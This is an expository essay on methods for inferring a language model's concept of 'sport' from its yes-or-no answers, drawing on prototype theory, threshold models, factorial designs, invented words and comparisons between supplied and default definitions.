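# Measuring a Language Model's Concept from Its Yes-or-No Classifications

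## What yes-or-no answers can show about a concept

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how passages continue, then trained further to answer questions. If asked whether chess is a sport, it will answer yes or no, usually with reasons. A single answer is weak evidence, but a researcher can use the pattern of answers about several dozen activities to try to work out how the model separates sports from other activities. Psychologists have studied people's categories in this way since at least the 1970s, asking questions such as whether a penguin is a bird or a tomato is a fruit.

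People also ask models yes-or-no questions about more consequential concepts than "sport". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that safety evaluations ask whether an action is acceptable, and that models that grade other models return a pass or a fail. Evaluators then treat the one-word answer as the model's judgment. The problem with this is easier to see with "sport" because so little depends on the answer.

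### Twenty activities, twenty answers

Suppose a researcher lists twenty activities: football, tennis, swimming, rowing, boxing, gymnastics, golf, archery, darts, snooker, competitive cheerleading, competitive ballroom dancing, chess, poker, hiking, cycling to work, gardening, cooking, reading and watching television. She asks the model about each one in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Each question takes the form "Is darts a sport?" and requests a one-word answer. Suppose the model answers yes for the first twelve activities and no for the other eight.

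A *concept* is a way of sorting cases into members and non-members, whether or not its user can state the rule. Its *extension* is the set of cases that fall under it. The researcher wants to know the extension of the model's concept of sport. So far, twelve cases seem to fall inside it and eight outside.

A *stated definition* is a rule in words, such as "a contest decided by bodily skill". Many people can tell sports from non-sports without a stated definition, and people who give one may not follow it. For example, someone can insist that sport is about bodily skill and still refuse to count darts. A model's answers about cases may also conflict with the definition it gives, which is a reason to examine both.

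A *borderline item* is an example whose membership is uncertain or disputed. Chess is the obvious one on this list. Football and watching television are included because a model that misclassified them would probably have misread the question.

### Why the list never settles the matter

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea of a concept. It starts with a set X of all the strings of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is any function f: X → {0,1}, where 1 marks a string as valid and 0 as invalid. One such function, f*, is the correct interpretation, and every other function is incorrect.

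For "sport", the researcher can limit the set to activities and does not need f*. There is no answer key for whether poker is a sport. She wants to know which function describes how the model sorts activities, whether or not it sorts them well. Each recorded answer gives the value of that function at one point, such as f(football) = 1 or f(chess) = 0.

Many different rules can fit the same twenty answers. "A contest that bodily skill decides" fits all of them, and so does "a contest that bodily skill decides and in which no animal takes part". These two rules classify show jumping differently, but it was not on the list. Adding it as a twenty-first question will eliminate one of them, but she will not have tested a rule that excludes engines until she asks about motor racing. If there were only 1,000 activities, twenty answers would leave 980 open, each of which could be 0 or 1, so 2⁹⁸⁰ different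 functions (roughly 10²⁹⁵) would agree with all the model's answers. The real number of activities has no limit, because people can combine existing ones, as in chess boxing, which alternates rounds of chess and boxing.

Nearly all of those functions are silly. Some accept football but reject five-a-side football, for example, and others accept, from some point on, exactly the activities whose names have an odd number of letters. Anyone who generalises from the list rules out such functions in advance, and needs a reason for doing so.

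A person's correct answers to a few questions are fairly good evidence that they understand a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that examinations work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A student who believes that a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake. They call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone set*. If a person's interpretation agrees with the correct interpretation, f*, on every item in the set, then it is f*. This guarantee depends on the range of interpretations that people hold. It carries over to language models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. This is doubtful, because the same researchers found models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

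A more limited inference relies on ordinary random sampling and needs no such assumption. If the researcher draws her activities at random from a fixed catalogue and a rule predicts 95 per cent of the model's answers, she can expect the rule to do about as well on another random draw from that catalogue. She cannot infer from this how well the rule would do on kinds of activity that the catalogue leaves out.

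The notation also assumes that there is a function to find, with one value for each case. If a model accepts darts on one occasion and rejects it on another, or accepts it under one wording but not another, its answers have not yet established a value for f(darts). Whether a single 0-or-1 sorting underlies the model's answers is an empirical question.

### Similarity and a threshold

The function describes which items get a yes and which get a no, but not how anyone arrives at those answers. The psychologist James Hampton's account of how people do so also supplies much of the vocabulary for measuring models. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) takes a concept to involve a prototype, a measure of similarity to it, and a threshold on that measure.

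The prototype is a set of unequally weighted attributes that describes the average or ideal member. It need not match any actual member, and its attributes can concern function or origin as much as looks. To classify a case, a person judges how similar it is to the prototype, based on how many of the attributes it has and how much weight they carry. The person answers yes if the similarity is above the threshold and no if it is below.

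This example uses invented numbers. The prototype of sport has four attributes, with the weights shown in the column headings, and the threshold is 6.

| Activity | Exertion (3) | Aim or coordination (2) | Contest (3) | Fixed rules (2) | Similarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Darts | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | yes |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | no |
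| Hiking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | no |

If the threshold is lowered to 4.5, chess counts as a sport, even though it is no more like football than before. Two people can therefore agree on how sport-like each activity is and still disagree about which ones are sports.

The table also shows how membership differs from *typicality*, which is how good an example of the category something is. Football and darts both get a yes, but football is the more typical sport. Similarly, robins and penguins are both clearly birds, but most English speakers consider the robin a better example. Osherson and Smith, two critics of prototype theory, concluded from such cases that different mental processes must produce the two judgments. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that both judgments can depend on a single scale of similarity. Typicality keeps rising with similarity,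 while degree of membership, M, stays at 0 for clear non-members, rises through a borderline region and then stays at 1.

The climb arises because the threshold varies between people and between occasions. M is the share of threshold positions that a case's similarity reaches. Hampton offers a simple curve for M, where S is the case's similarity and the borderline region runs from L to H. In the lower half of the region M = 2 × ((S − L)/(H − L))², and in the upper half M = 1 − 2 × ((H − S)/(H − L))². If the invented region runs from 4 to 8, M is 0 for hiking, 0.125 for chess, 0.875 for darts and 1 for football. An activity with a similarity of 9 would also have an M of 1, though it would be less typical than football.

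The fit with human data is good, with some exceptions. Hampton (1998) took 482 items in 17 categories from a study by McCloskey and Glucksberg, in which one group of people had rated typicality and another had answered yes or no to whether each item belonged to its category. Typicality alone predicted about 86 per cent of the variance in how often people said yes, after a correction for the different mix of items in each category. In some categories, such as sport, the share of yes answers rose smoothly with typicality, but in the fish category it ranged from 20 to 90 per cent among items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6.

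The different rates at which membership and typicality rise do not explain the 36 items that lay far off the curve. People called sea mammals fish less often than their typicality would predict, and called tomatoes fruit more often. Hampton attributes much of this to appearance, which affects typicality ratings more than membership decisions. Some concepts do not fit the scheme at all. A typical grandmother has white hair and makes biscuits, but a woman is a grandmother because she is the mother of a parent. A model's rating of how typical chess is of sport therefore does not show whether the model counts chess as a sport.

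Other psychologists doubt that similarity decides membership even in ordinary cases. Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter coin and the smallest pizza. Of those asked to categorise it, 63 per cent called it a pizza, but 69 per cent of those asked to judge similarity found it more like the quarter. Hampton replies that quarters may have a stricter threshold for membership than pizzas. That explains the result, but a threshold that can vary between concepts could explain many other mismatches between similarity and membership too. He has more trouble with another of Rips's cases, in which hazardous chemicals turn a bird-like creature into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticises the design but allows that such outlandish examples may break the link between similarity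 and membership.

None of this is evidence about language models, which may not compare cases with prototypes. It does show that a yes-or-no answer can come from applying a threshold to a graded quantity, in which case the answer reveals only which side of the threshold the case fell on.

### What goes into one recorded answer

In the original account anything above the threshold gets a yes every time. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, let chance in. They gave 250 students eight categories of 24 items each, sports among them, and fitted a formula from aptitude testing:

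Probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is the item's position on the similarity scale, θ is the person's threshold, and α sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises with β. A person with a low θ is a liberal categoriser, who accepts more items, and one with a high θ is conservative. An item at the threshold gets a yes half the time. With α at 1, an item one unit above the threshold gets a yes 73 per cent of the time, and an item three units above gets one 95 per cent of the time. For sports, the item positions estimated from the yes-or-no answers correlated at .98 with typicality ratings from a separate group of students, so the scale appears to track similarity.

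A language model's answers can also reflect an *answering habit*, a preference for a word, position, label or kind of verdict that does not depend on the case. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave moral stories to eight models in six languages and found a lean towards "no" on plain yes-or-no questions in every combination of model and language. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests a very different skill, reports that the direction depends on the model and that some models lean strongly towards "yes". It is therefore sensible not to assume a direction for a new model or subject.

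A recorded answer depends on how well the case fits the model's concept, the threshold for answering "yes", the model's answering habits and chance. If a model answers "no" when asked whether chess is a sport, chess may fit its concept of sport badly, or fit rather well but fall short of a demanding threshold. The model may also tend to answer "no" whatever the activity, or it might have answered "yes" to the same question a minute later. A single "no" is compatible with all of these explanations.

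Repeating a question deals with some of the chance in the answers, but it matters whether the researcher asks the same model again or asks different models. Hampton points out that if 60 per cent of people say that chess is a sport, everyone might be unsure and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60 per cent might be firmly convinced and the rest firmly opposed. When researchers asked people again some weeks later, they found a mixture of the two. Pooling the answers of ten models creates the same ambiguity, which a researcher can avoid by asking each model the question ten times.

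Threshold and habit are harder to distinguish, because a high threshold and a habit of saying "no" both reduce the number of yes answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgments under uncertainty, groups the two as the criterion, the tendency to give one answer more than the other. It separates this from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies the distinction to language models and notes that a bias towards one answer shifts all cases alike, so it cannot reverse their order. A general bias towards "no" would therefore not explain why a model said yes to hiking more often than to football. But when the order is sensible and only the number of yes answers looks low, one question per activity cannot show whether the model has a strict concept or a habit of saying "no". To find out, the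 researcher needs a second wording, in which the same judgment calls for the opposite answer.

A model's *applied concept* is how it sorts items after a researcher has allowed for its answering habits and for chance. It includes the model's threshold for calling something a sport, because that threshold partly determines what the model counts as one.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The model's concept of sport excludes chess" can mean several things, and some of them need far more support than twenty answers can give.

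The weakest claim that yes-or-no answers can support is that the model answers in a particular pattern. The evidence needed is a record of the answers, the model version, the exact wording and the settings, with enough repetitions to show that the pattern is stable. The claim covers only the activities tested, under the wording used, and it could be true even if the model's refusals came entirely from habit.

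A stronger claim is that the model applies this concept across tasks. If it does, the boundary that the researcher inferred from the twenty answers should predict the model's answers about new activities and under new wordings, as well as its behavior in tasks that don't ask "Is this a sport?" She might have the model choose stories for a newspaper's sports pages, list sports for a school, or find the smallest change that would turn a described activity into a sport. Mancoridis and colleagues use similar tasks, in which a model has to classify, generate and edit examples. A model that puts chess on the school's list fails this test if it answers "no" when asked whether chess is a sport, even if it gives that answer consistently.

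The strongest claim is that the model represents the concept internally. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state of a system to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, meaning that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. The state must also play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman requires the behaviour to be robust but not successful, so a model that consistently sorted sports in an eccentric way could still qualify. He leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts.

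Yes-or-no answers give evidence about a concept's robustness and little else. To find out whether the model holds the relevant information, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read the feature off the model's internal activity. A probe that could tell sports from non-sports would show that the information is there but, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also alter the internal state and see how the answer changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a story in which a character called Maxi believes that something is in the blue cupboard. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look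 in the green cupboard, the representation is probably a cause of the answer. The same work rates such interventions as the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition, but also as scarce, partly because they require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outside researchers cannot perform them on a model that its developer offers only as a paid service.

A model's answers can also fail to reflect the information inside it. Laubrock tested six open-weight models, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, on whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several of the raw models did not use this information in their answers. The later training fixed this. For those raw models, yes-or-no answers and probe results would have been equally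 poor guides to each other.

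## Choosing the examples to present

The researcher's choice of examples determines which descriptions of the model's concept she can rule out. A different list of twenty activities could have made the same model appear to have a different concept of sport. If every activity on the list were either a strenuous contest or a quiet pastime, she could not tell whether the model's answers depended on exertion or competition.

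### What each kind of example is for

Clear members and clear non-members, like football and watching television on the first list, help check that the model has understood the task. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tests what models infer about one bear from statements about all bears or some bears. It uses this kind of check to choose its categories, keeping only those for which both tested models answered all 20 screening questions correctly. The drawback of such a strict filter is that it leaves only categories that are easy for the models.

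Borderline items reveal much more about where the boundary lies than clear cases such as football, which almost any concept of sport includes. Suppose the researcher knows where an item sits on the similarity scale. Under the formula that Verheyen, Hampton and Storms fitted to students' answers, one answer about that item then gives α² × p × (1 − p) units of statistical information about the threshold, where p is the probability of a yes. With α at 1, that is 0.25 for an item that gets a yes half the time and 0.0475 for one that gets a yes 95 per cent of the time. The researcher would need about five answers about the clearer item to learn as much as from one about the borderline item.

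The researcher cannot know in advance which items are borderline for the model. People argue about whether chess is a sport, but a model might answer no every time. She can run a pilot in which she asks about sixty activities several times each, then add more activities like the ones that got mixed answers. She should collect new answers for the real measurement, because some items will have looked borderline in the pilot only by chance.

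The tone of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether a case is borderline. The US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that a model asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping gave an unqualified yes under some prompts, and a no with a tidy explanation under others.

To find out what the boundary depends on, the researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in one feature. Linguists call these *minimal pairs*. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with bringing the method to the systematic evaluation of language models in 2018, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. A pair for "sport" might be a group of people racing each other up a hill and the same group walking up it together.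 If the model answers yes to the race and no to the walk, competition changed the answer, at least for this activity. If it gives the same answer to both, competition may not matter, or some other feature may already have determined the answer.

Non-members that resemble members are useful too, because similarity and membership usually go together, so a model could do well using similarity alone. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, gave each category as many non-members as members. They chose half of the non-members to be as similar to the category as possible and half to be as dissimilar as possible. On one of their measures, based on which of three objects people picked as the odd one out, a bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is (0.92 against 0.82).

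They then told four small open-weight models that the category had some property, such as being "daxable", and asked whether the other item had it too. With items chosen by that measure, the models favoured the right answer for 79 to 85 per cent of pairs. But the probability of a yes also correlated with similarity (0.59 to 0.68), so both membership and similarity affected the answers. A study of "sport" could use furniture removal in the same way as the bee, since it is strenuous and takes teamwork.

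### Crossing three features

A *factorial design* tests every combination of several features, whereas a minimal pair tests one feature against one background. Suppose the researcher chooses physical effort, competition and formal rules, each either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. She writes ten basic activities and eight versions of each, one for each combination. In one activity, people carry stones across a courtyard. The stones weigh 20 kilograms or 20 grams, two groups try to finish first or everyone works together, and the carriers follow a written rulebook or do as they like. She asks the model ten times whether each version is a sport, always in a fresh conversation, which gives 100 answers for each combination. The yes-rates below are invented.

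| Physical effort | Competition | Formal rules | Yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 96 |
| yes | yes | no | 80 |
| yes | no | yes | 30 |
| yes | no | no | 14 |
| no | yes | yes | 36 |
| no | yes | no | 20 |
| no | no | yes | 6 |
| no | no | no | 2 |

The effect of a feature is the average yes-rate of the four rows that have it minus the average of the four that lack it:

- Effort: (96 + 80 + 30 + 14)/4 − (36 + 20 + 6 + 2)/4 = 55 − 16 = 39 points
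- Competition: (96 + 80 + 36 + 20)/4 − (30 + 14 + 6 + 2)/4 = 58 − 13 = 45 points
- Rules: (96 + 30 + 36 + 6)/4 − (80 + 14 + 20 + 2)/4 = 42 − 29 = 13 points

These averages don't show that each feature raises the yes-rate much more when the other is present. Competition raises the rate from 22 to 88 (66 points) when an activity is strenuous, but only from 4 to 28 (24 points) when it is not. The difference between the two gains, 42 points, is the *interaction* between effort and competition. (Some textbooks halve this number.)

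A threshold can produce an interaction in the answers even when the features simply add up, so an interaction doesn't show that the model has a special rule about the combination. With the invented weights of the earlier prototype table, an activity with rules and only one of the other two features scores 5 and misses the threshold of 6, while an activity with all three scores 8 and passes.

Suppose that the researcher had used only activities in which effort and competition were both present or both absent. She would have four rows, with yes-rates of 96, 80, 6 and 2. The strenuous activities average 88 and the others 4, so effort appears to raise the yes-rate by 84 points. Competition appears to have the same effect, because the calculation uses the same rows. "A sport is a strenuous activity" and "a sport is a competition" fit these answers equally well, and asking each question a thousand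 times would not distinguish between them. The full table shows that both are wrong, because strenuous activities without competition average 22 and competitions without effort average 28.

Lists of familiar activities are prone to this fault. Football, tennis, rowing and boxing have both features, and reading, cooking and watching television have neither. Hiking and chess break the pattern, but they are only two items, and each differs from football in many other ways. This is the main reason to write descriptions instead of relying on named activities.

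Even the full design covers only the features someone thought of. Darts and chess both belong in the row with competition and rules but no effort, yet in the invented study the model accepted darts and rejected chess. Some feature outside the design must separate them, probably bodily skill. Adding skill as a fourth feature would double the table to sixteen rows. The extra rows matter less with a model than with people, who get tired. In the factorial surveys used for *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), the model rates every combination of attributes, whereas people may rate only a sample large enough to estimate the effects.

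### What makes something a mop

Musker and Pavlick (2023) varied features in this way in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, a study of two OpenAI models. They took their scenarios from a 2004 experiment on people by the psychologists Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman, whose theory about words for household objects was that people think of these objects in terms of causes. In this theory, the reason someone made an object matters mainly because it affects the object's physical structure, and the user's goal matters mainly because it affects what the user does. Someone who already knows the structure and the action should therefore pay less attention to why the object was made and what the user's goal is.

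In the basic "mop" scenario, Jane wants to wipe up some spilt water and makes an object for the purpose, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick. Later John, who also has a spill to deal with, presses the cloth against the water. Four other versions each spoil one element:

- History: the cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane is clearing out the attic.
- Structure: the bundle consists of plastic bags.
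- Goal: John is looking for something to eat and picks up the object absent-mindedly.
- Action: John presses the bare wooden end against the water.

The questions were whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop, whether the scenario illustrated the function of a mop, and whether John was likely to have wiped up the spill. There were similar scenarios for "pencil" and "whistle".

GPT-4's answers depended on much the same things as people's. Its judgments about function and outcome fell far more when the structure or action changed than when the history or goal did. For the naming question, structure mattered more than anything else. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings.

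The correlation for GPT-3 was 0.81, nearly as high, but the pattern was different. The theory predicts that structure will matter more than history, and action more than goal, for each of the three questions. GPT-3 matched only four of these six predictions. When deciding what to call the object, it gave more weight than people did to the action, such as holding a mop upside down. It also hardly distinguished between the questions. People's answers about naming and about outcomes correlated at 0.64 and GPT-4's at 0.58, but GPT-3's answers to any two questions correlated at 0.93 or more. Most of these differences would not show up in an overall correlation with human answers.

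The yes-or-no format also hid a small effect. When only the history or the goal changed, people's ratings on a seven-point scale fell slightly. GPT-4's ratings on the same scale also fell, but its yes-or-no answers did not show the drop. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, says that spoiling any factor made GPT-4 apply the word less readily, which is true only of the ratings. It adds that the behaviour could be read as evidence of causal models inside GPT-4. Musker and Pavlick more cautiously suggest that if a model trained mostly on text can pass a test of this kind, the test may not measure what psychologists thought it measured in people.

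The study covers only three objects, and not all its items work as intended. An odd answer is sometimes a sign of a badly written example. In one whistle scenario, a man whispers his dog's name into a shell instead of blowing into it, and the expected answer is that the dog won't come. GPT-3 answered that it would, which is reasonable, since dogs often respond to their names. When the researchers replaced the name with a random word, GPT-3 changed its answer.

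### Later factorial studies

The mop scenarios mostly changed one element at a time, so they could reveal few interactions. Later studies of legal concepts test every combination of their features. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes one such design, in which an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both the rule's text and its purpose, and someone barefoot with clean feet violates neither. Only the other two cases, someone in brand-new shoes and someone barefoot with filthy feet, can show whether "breaking a rule" means violating its text or its purpose.

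*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated an experiment by Christopher Jaeger on what people consider negligent. Each story described an accident that followed when someone failed to take a precaution. The precaution was either common (90 per cent of people took it) or rare (10 per cent), and either cheap or expensive. On a 21-point scale of negligence, Jaeger's participants were about 5 points harsher when the precaution was common, but only 1.1 points harsher when it was cheap, a difference that could easily have been chance. Together, seven models told to play invented people ranked the two features in the same order but showed larger effects, 9.7 and 4.4 points, though one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave more weight to cost. A factorial design can therefore find the right ranking of features in a model but give a poor idea of how much each one matters to people.

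Arbel put every story in a fresh session. Showing a model two nearly identical stories together may reveal that the difference between them is being tested, which can change its answers. Musker and Pavlick had instead let each model see its previous answers, as a human participant would remember them. This makes the comparison with people fairer but can also reveal what is being tested. Separate conversations are safer for a minimal pair about "sport".

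### Invented words

The claim that football is a sport appears so often in a model's training data that the model could repeat it without applying any concept. Psychologists met a similar problem with people and solved it with invented words. In the "wug" test of 1958, Jean Berko had people form the plurals of words they had never heard. As *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) explains, English speakers choose the plural ending based on the word's last sound, so they must be applying a rule rather than remembering the answer.

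Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, used an invented word for a family of concepts. In their example, Alice has 3 of 10 apples and does not have "bnik" of them. Then she has 10 of 15, and this time she does. The model has to answer whether she has bnik of the apples when she has 10 of 20. If "bnik" means "more than five", the answer is yes, and if it means "more than half", the answer is no. Two examples are not enough, so the actual prompts contained twenty, ten positive and ten negative. They tested each concept with 1,000 questions, half with the answer yes, so a model that always answered yes would score 50 per cent.

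The researchers generated the concepts from a small logical language with comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or". They measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" has a complexity of 1, while "between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3 because it needs two comparisons and an "and". They also discarded concepts that had almost the same answers as simpler ones. "More than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7" differ only at 7, so a model that had learned the wrong one would still score almost perfectly. The sport example has the same problem because effort and competition overlap.

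They tested 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity. As complexity rose from 1 to 5, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and from 90 to 74 per cent for Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models tested. Accuracy also fell for the other two models. Simpler concepts were easier to learn from examples, as they are for people, though the tests used a single question template and only numerical concepts. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models were better than symbolic programs with built-in logic at predicting how people learn logical rules.

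Invented words reduce the influence of stored associations but do not remove it. "More than half" is a familiar idea whatever it is called, and the invented word could itself suggest something. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the effect of wording by replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of their questions, and the models' accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. They also asked questions in which the two properties did not match, such as whether robins have feps given that birds are daxable. The models correctly favoured "no" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases.

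Another limit is that "bnik" tests how well a model learns a new concept, but the researcher with the sports list wants to know about a concept the model already has. She should keep the word "sport" and invent the activities, as in the stone-carrying example.

Examples placed in the prompt to teach a concept can also distort the concept that a researcher wants to measure. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave small models short lists of words and measured how the earlier words changed the internal representation of the last one. In Gemma 2 2B, lists that opened with typical sports pushed the representation in a direction that the researchers associated with "sport" several words sooner than lists that opened with less typical sports. Across their models, reordering the same words also changed the representation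 considerably.

### How a selection can mislead

Published examples may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*. In one famous example, surgeons alter a raccoon to look and smell like a skunk. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) quotes a model's reply that the animal is still a raccoon because its genetic makeup has not changed. This is the standard human answer, but the example dates from the 1980s, so the model may have read both the question and the answer. The risk has grown for the classic research on categories because *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) digitised and released several of the original datasets, including the one by McCloskey and Glucksberg that Hampton analysed. Newer models may therefore have seen both the items and people's responses.

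One check is to compare published items with altered versions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with 30 moral scenarios on which models had matched human judgments well. Small rewordings that changed the meaning shifted people's ratings but hardly shifted the models'. For example, people considered it unethical to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, whereas the models tended to rate both as unethical. The effect was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old, so its size may not carry over to current models. Either memory of the original items or a general tendency to respond similarly to similar text would explain the result.

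Having a model write new items saves time, but if the tested model writes them, it will probably produce activities that are easy for it to classify. Its "non-sports" will be things that it already rejects, and cases where its concept is uncertain or peculiar may never come up. Using a different model or a human writer helps, and the write-up should say who wrote the items. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that its case author wrote one set of cases without a model's help and that DeepSeek drafted the close variants in another.

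Surface cues can mislead the researcher no matter who writes the items. If every competitive version of an activity mentions "teams" and "players", the model could be responding to words that often appear near "sport" rather than to competition. The researcher can vary the vocabulary, keep the versions equally long and include a few decoys, such as a team of accountants racing to meet a deadline.

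A single word can be ambiguous. "Squash" is also a vegetable and "cricket" also an insect, so a no may be a correct answer about the wrong thing. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) excludes words with two senses for this reason. It also reports that its remaining nouns over-represent natural kinds, because of how the creators of one source database compiled their word list. A list of activities taken from an Olympic programme would similarly over-represent sports with international federations.

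A shortage of borderline items may be the most common fault, because it makes results look better. Two models might agree about every clear case and disagree about every borderline one. On a list of 38 clear cases and 2 borderline ones, they would agree 95 per cent of the time, and a reader would assume that they share a concept. On a list with 20 of each, they would agree half the time. Because agreement depends on the mix of items, the researcher should report the results for borderline items separately and say how she chose those items.

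## Separating the model's own concept from a supplied definition

A researcher who asks "Is chess a sport?" without defining "sport" measures the model's *default concept*, the concept it applies to a word when the prompt gives no definition. She can instead state a definition in the prompt and tell the model to apply it. With this *supplied definition*, she hopes to measure how the model applies the stated rule.

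Whether to supply a definition depends on what the researcher wants to know. The model's default concept matters if she wants to predict how it will behave when a user mentions sport in passing. A council that uses a model to sort funding applications from sports clubs wants the model to apply the council's own rule, without its default concept affecting whether chess counts.

Supplying a definition doesn't remove the model's default concepts, because the model still applies them to the words in the definition. If the prompt defines a sport as "a contest that bodily skill decides", the model must use its default concept of "bodily skill" to judge whether throwing a dart requires it.

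### What the bare word leaves open

Political scientists have the same problem with "protest". *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks, the written rules researchers follow to sort news reports into categories. The codebook of ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes online protests and violence by protesters. The codebook of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both. Neither codebook is wrong, since they serve different purposes.

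Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition: the bare word, a dictionary entry, and a stipulative definition, which fixes a meaning for one particular use. Human coders used to push researchers to write stipulative definitions by asking awkward questions, such as whether labour strikes count. A model given only the word "protest" labels every article without prompting the researcher to settle such cases. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure" because the labels look plausible and the researcher may never notice that she hasn't decided what she is measuring.

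They add a simulation in which peaceful protests slightly raise some outcome, violent ones sharply lower it, and the researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests only. When the simulated codebook did not mention violence, the estimate was wrong however accurate the simulated model was. A statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels didn't help, because the experts had worked from the same incomplete codebook. This result follows from how they built the simulation, so it illustrates more than it tests their argument that greater accuracy can't make up for an incomplete codebook, but the argument seems right even without the simulation.

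The researcher with the sports list, by contrast, wants the model to fill the gaps, because she is studying how it fills them. Her mistake would be to give the model only the word and then report the results as if the model had applied a definition she had in mind.

### A familiar word next to a definition

If a prompt contains both the word "sport" and a definition of it, the model's answers may reflect a mixture of its own concept and the definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) warns that a model with a full codebook in its prompt may still rely on what it learned about the category names in training. Correct answers about clear cases such as football do not rule this out, because a model could ignore the definition and still get them right.

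Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found signs of such a mixture in the detection of toxic comments. Their datasets define toxicity differently. One about gaming covers any disruptive behaviour, while others require an attack on a group. They asked nine models what makes content toxic and measured how closely each explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). The association remained positive when the prompt included the definition. Adding instructions and examples corrected only 34.8 per cent of the errors the models made when given just the name of the task. Definitions borrowed from the wrong dataset changed the models' answers without lowering their reported confidence,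 so asking a model how sure it is will not reveal a mismatch.

To separate the influence of the model's default concept from that of a supplied definition, the researcher first needs items that fit one but not the other. Suppose she defines a sport as "a contest with agreed rules". Chess fits this definition but, in the invented study, falls outside the model's default concept, so it is a useful item. She then changes one part of the prompt at a time.

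| Change to the prompt | Definition in the prompt | Question | Answer by the definition | Answer by the default concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a definition | A sport is a contest with agreed rules. | Is chess a sport? | yes | no |
| Replace the word | A K-activity is a contest with agreed rules. | Is chess a K-activity? | yes | none |
| Swap the definitions | A pastime is a contest with agreed rules. A sport is any other leisure activity. | Is football a sport? | no | yes |
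| Add a clause | A sport is a contest with agreed rules and strenuous effort. | Is darts a sport? | no | yes |

Replacing the familiar word with a meaningless label tests how the model applies the definition without that word. Suppose the model accepts chess 10 per cent of the time with the word alone, 90 per cent with the definition and the label "K-activity", and 60 per cent with the definition and the word. Adding the definition to the word then raises the yes-rate by 50 percentage points, and the word accounts for the remaining 30-point gap. The split could differ for other activities. As with "bnik", the model may still recognise the familiar idea behind the new label, in which case the comparison would understate the word's influence.

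Leaving the old names somewhere in the prompt can easily spoil these tests. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open-weight models classified political events, using both meaningless and swapped labels. The instructions and some of the definitions still mentioned the original names, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results do not isolate the effect of familiar words. A definition of "pastime" that ended with "unlike a sport" would cause the same problem.

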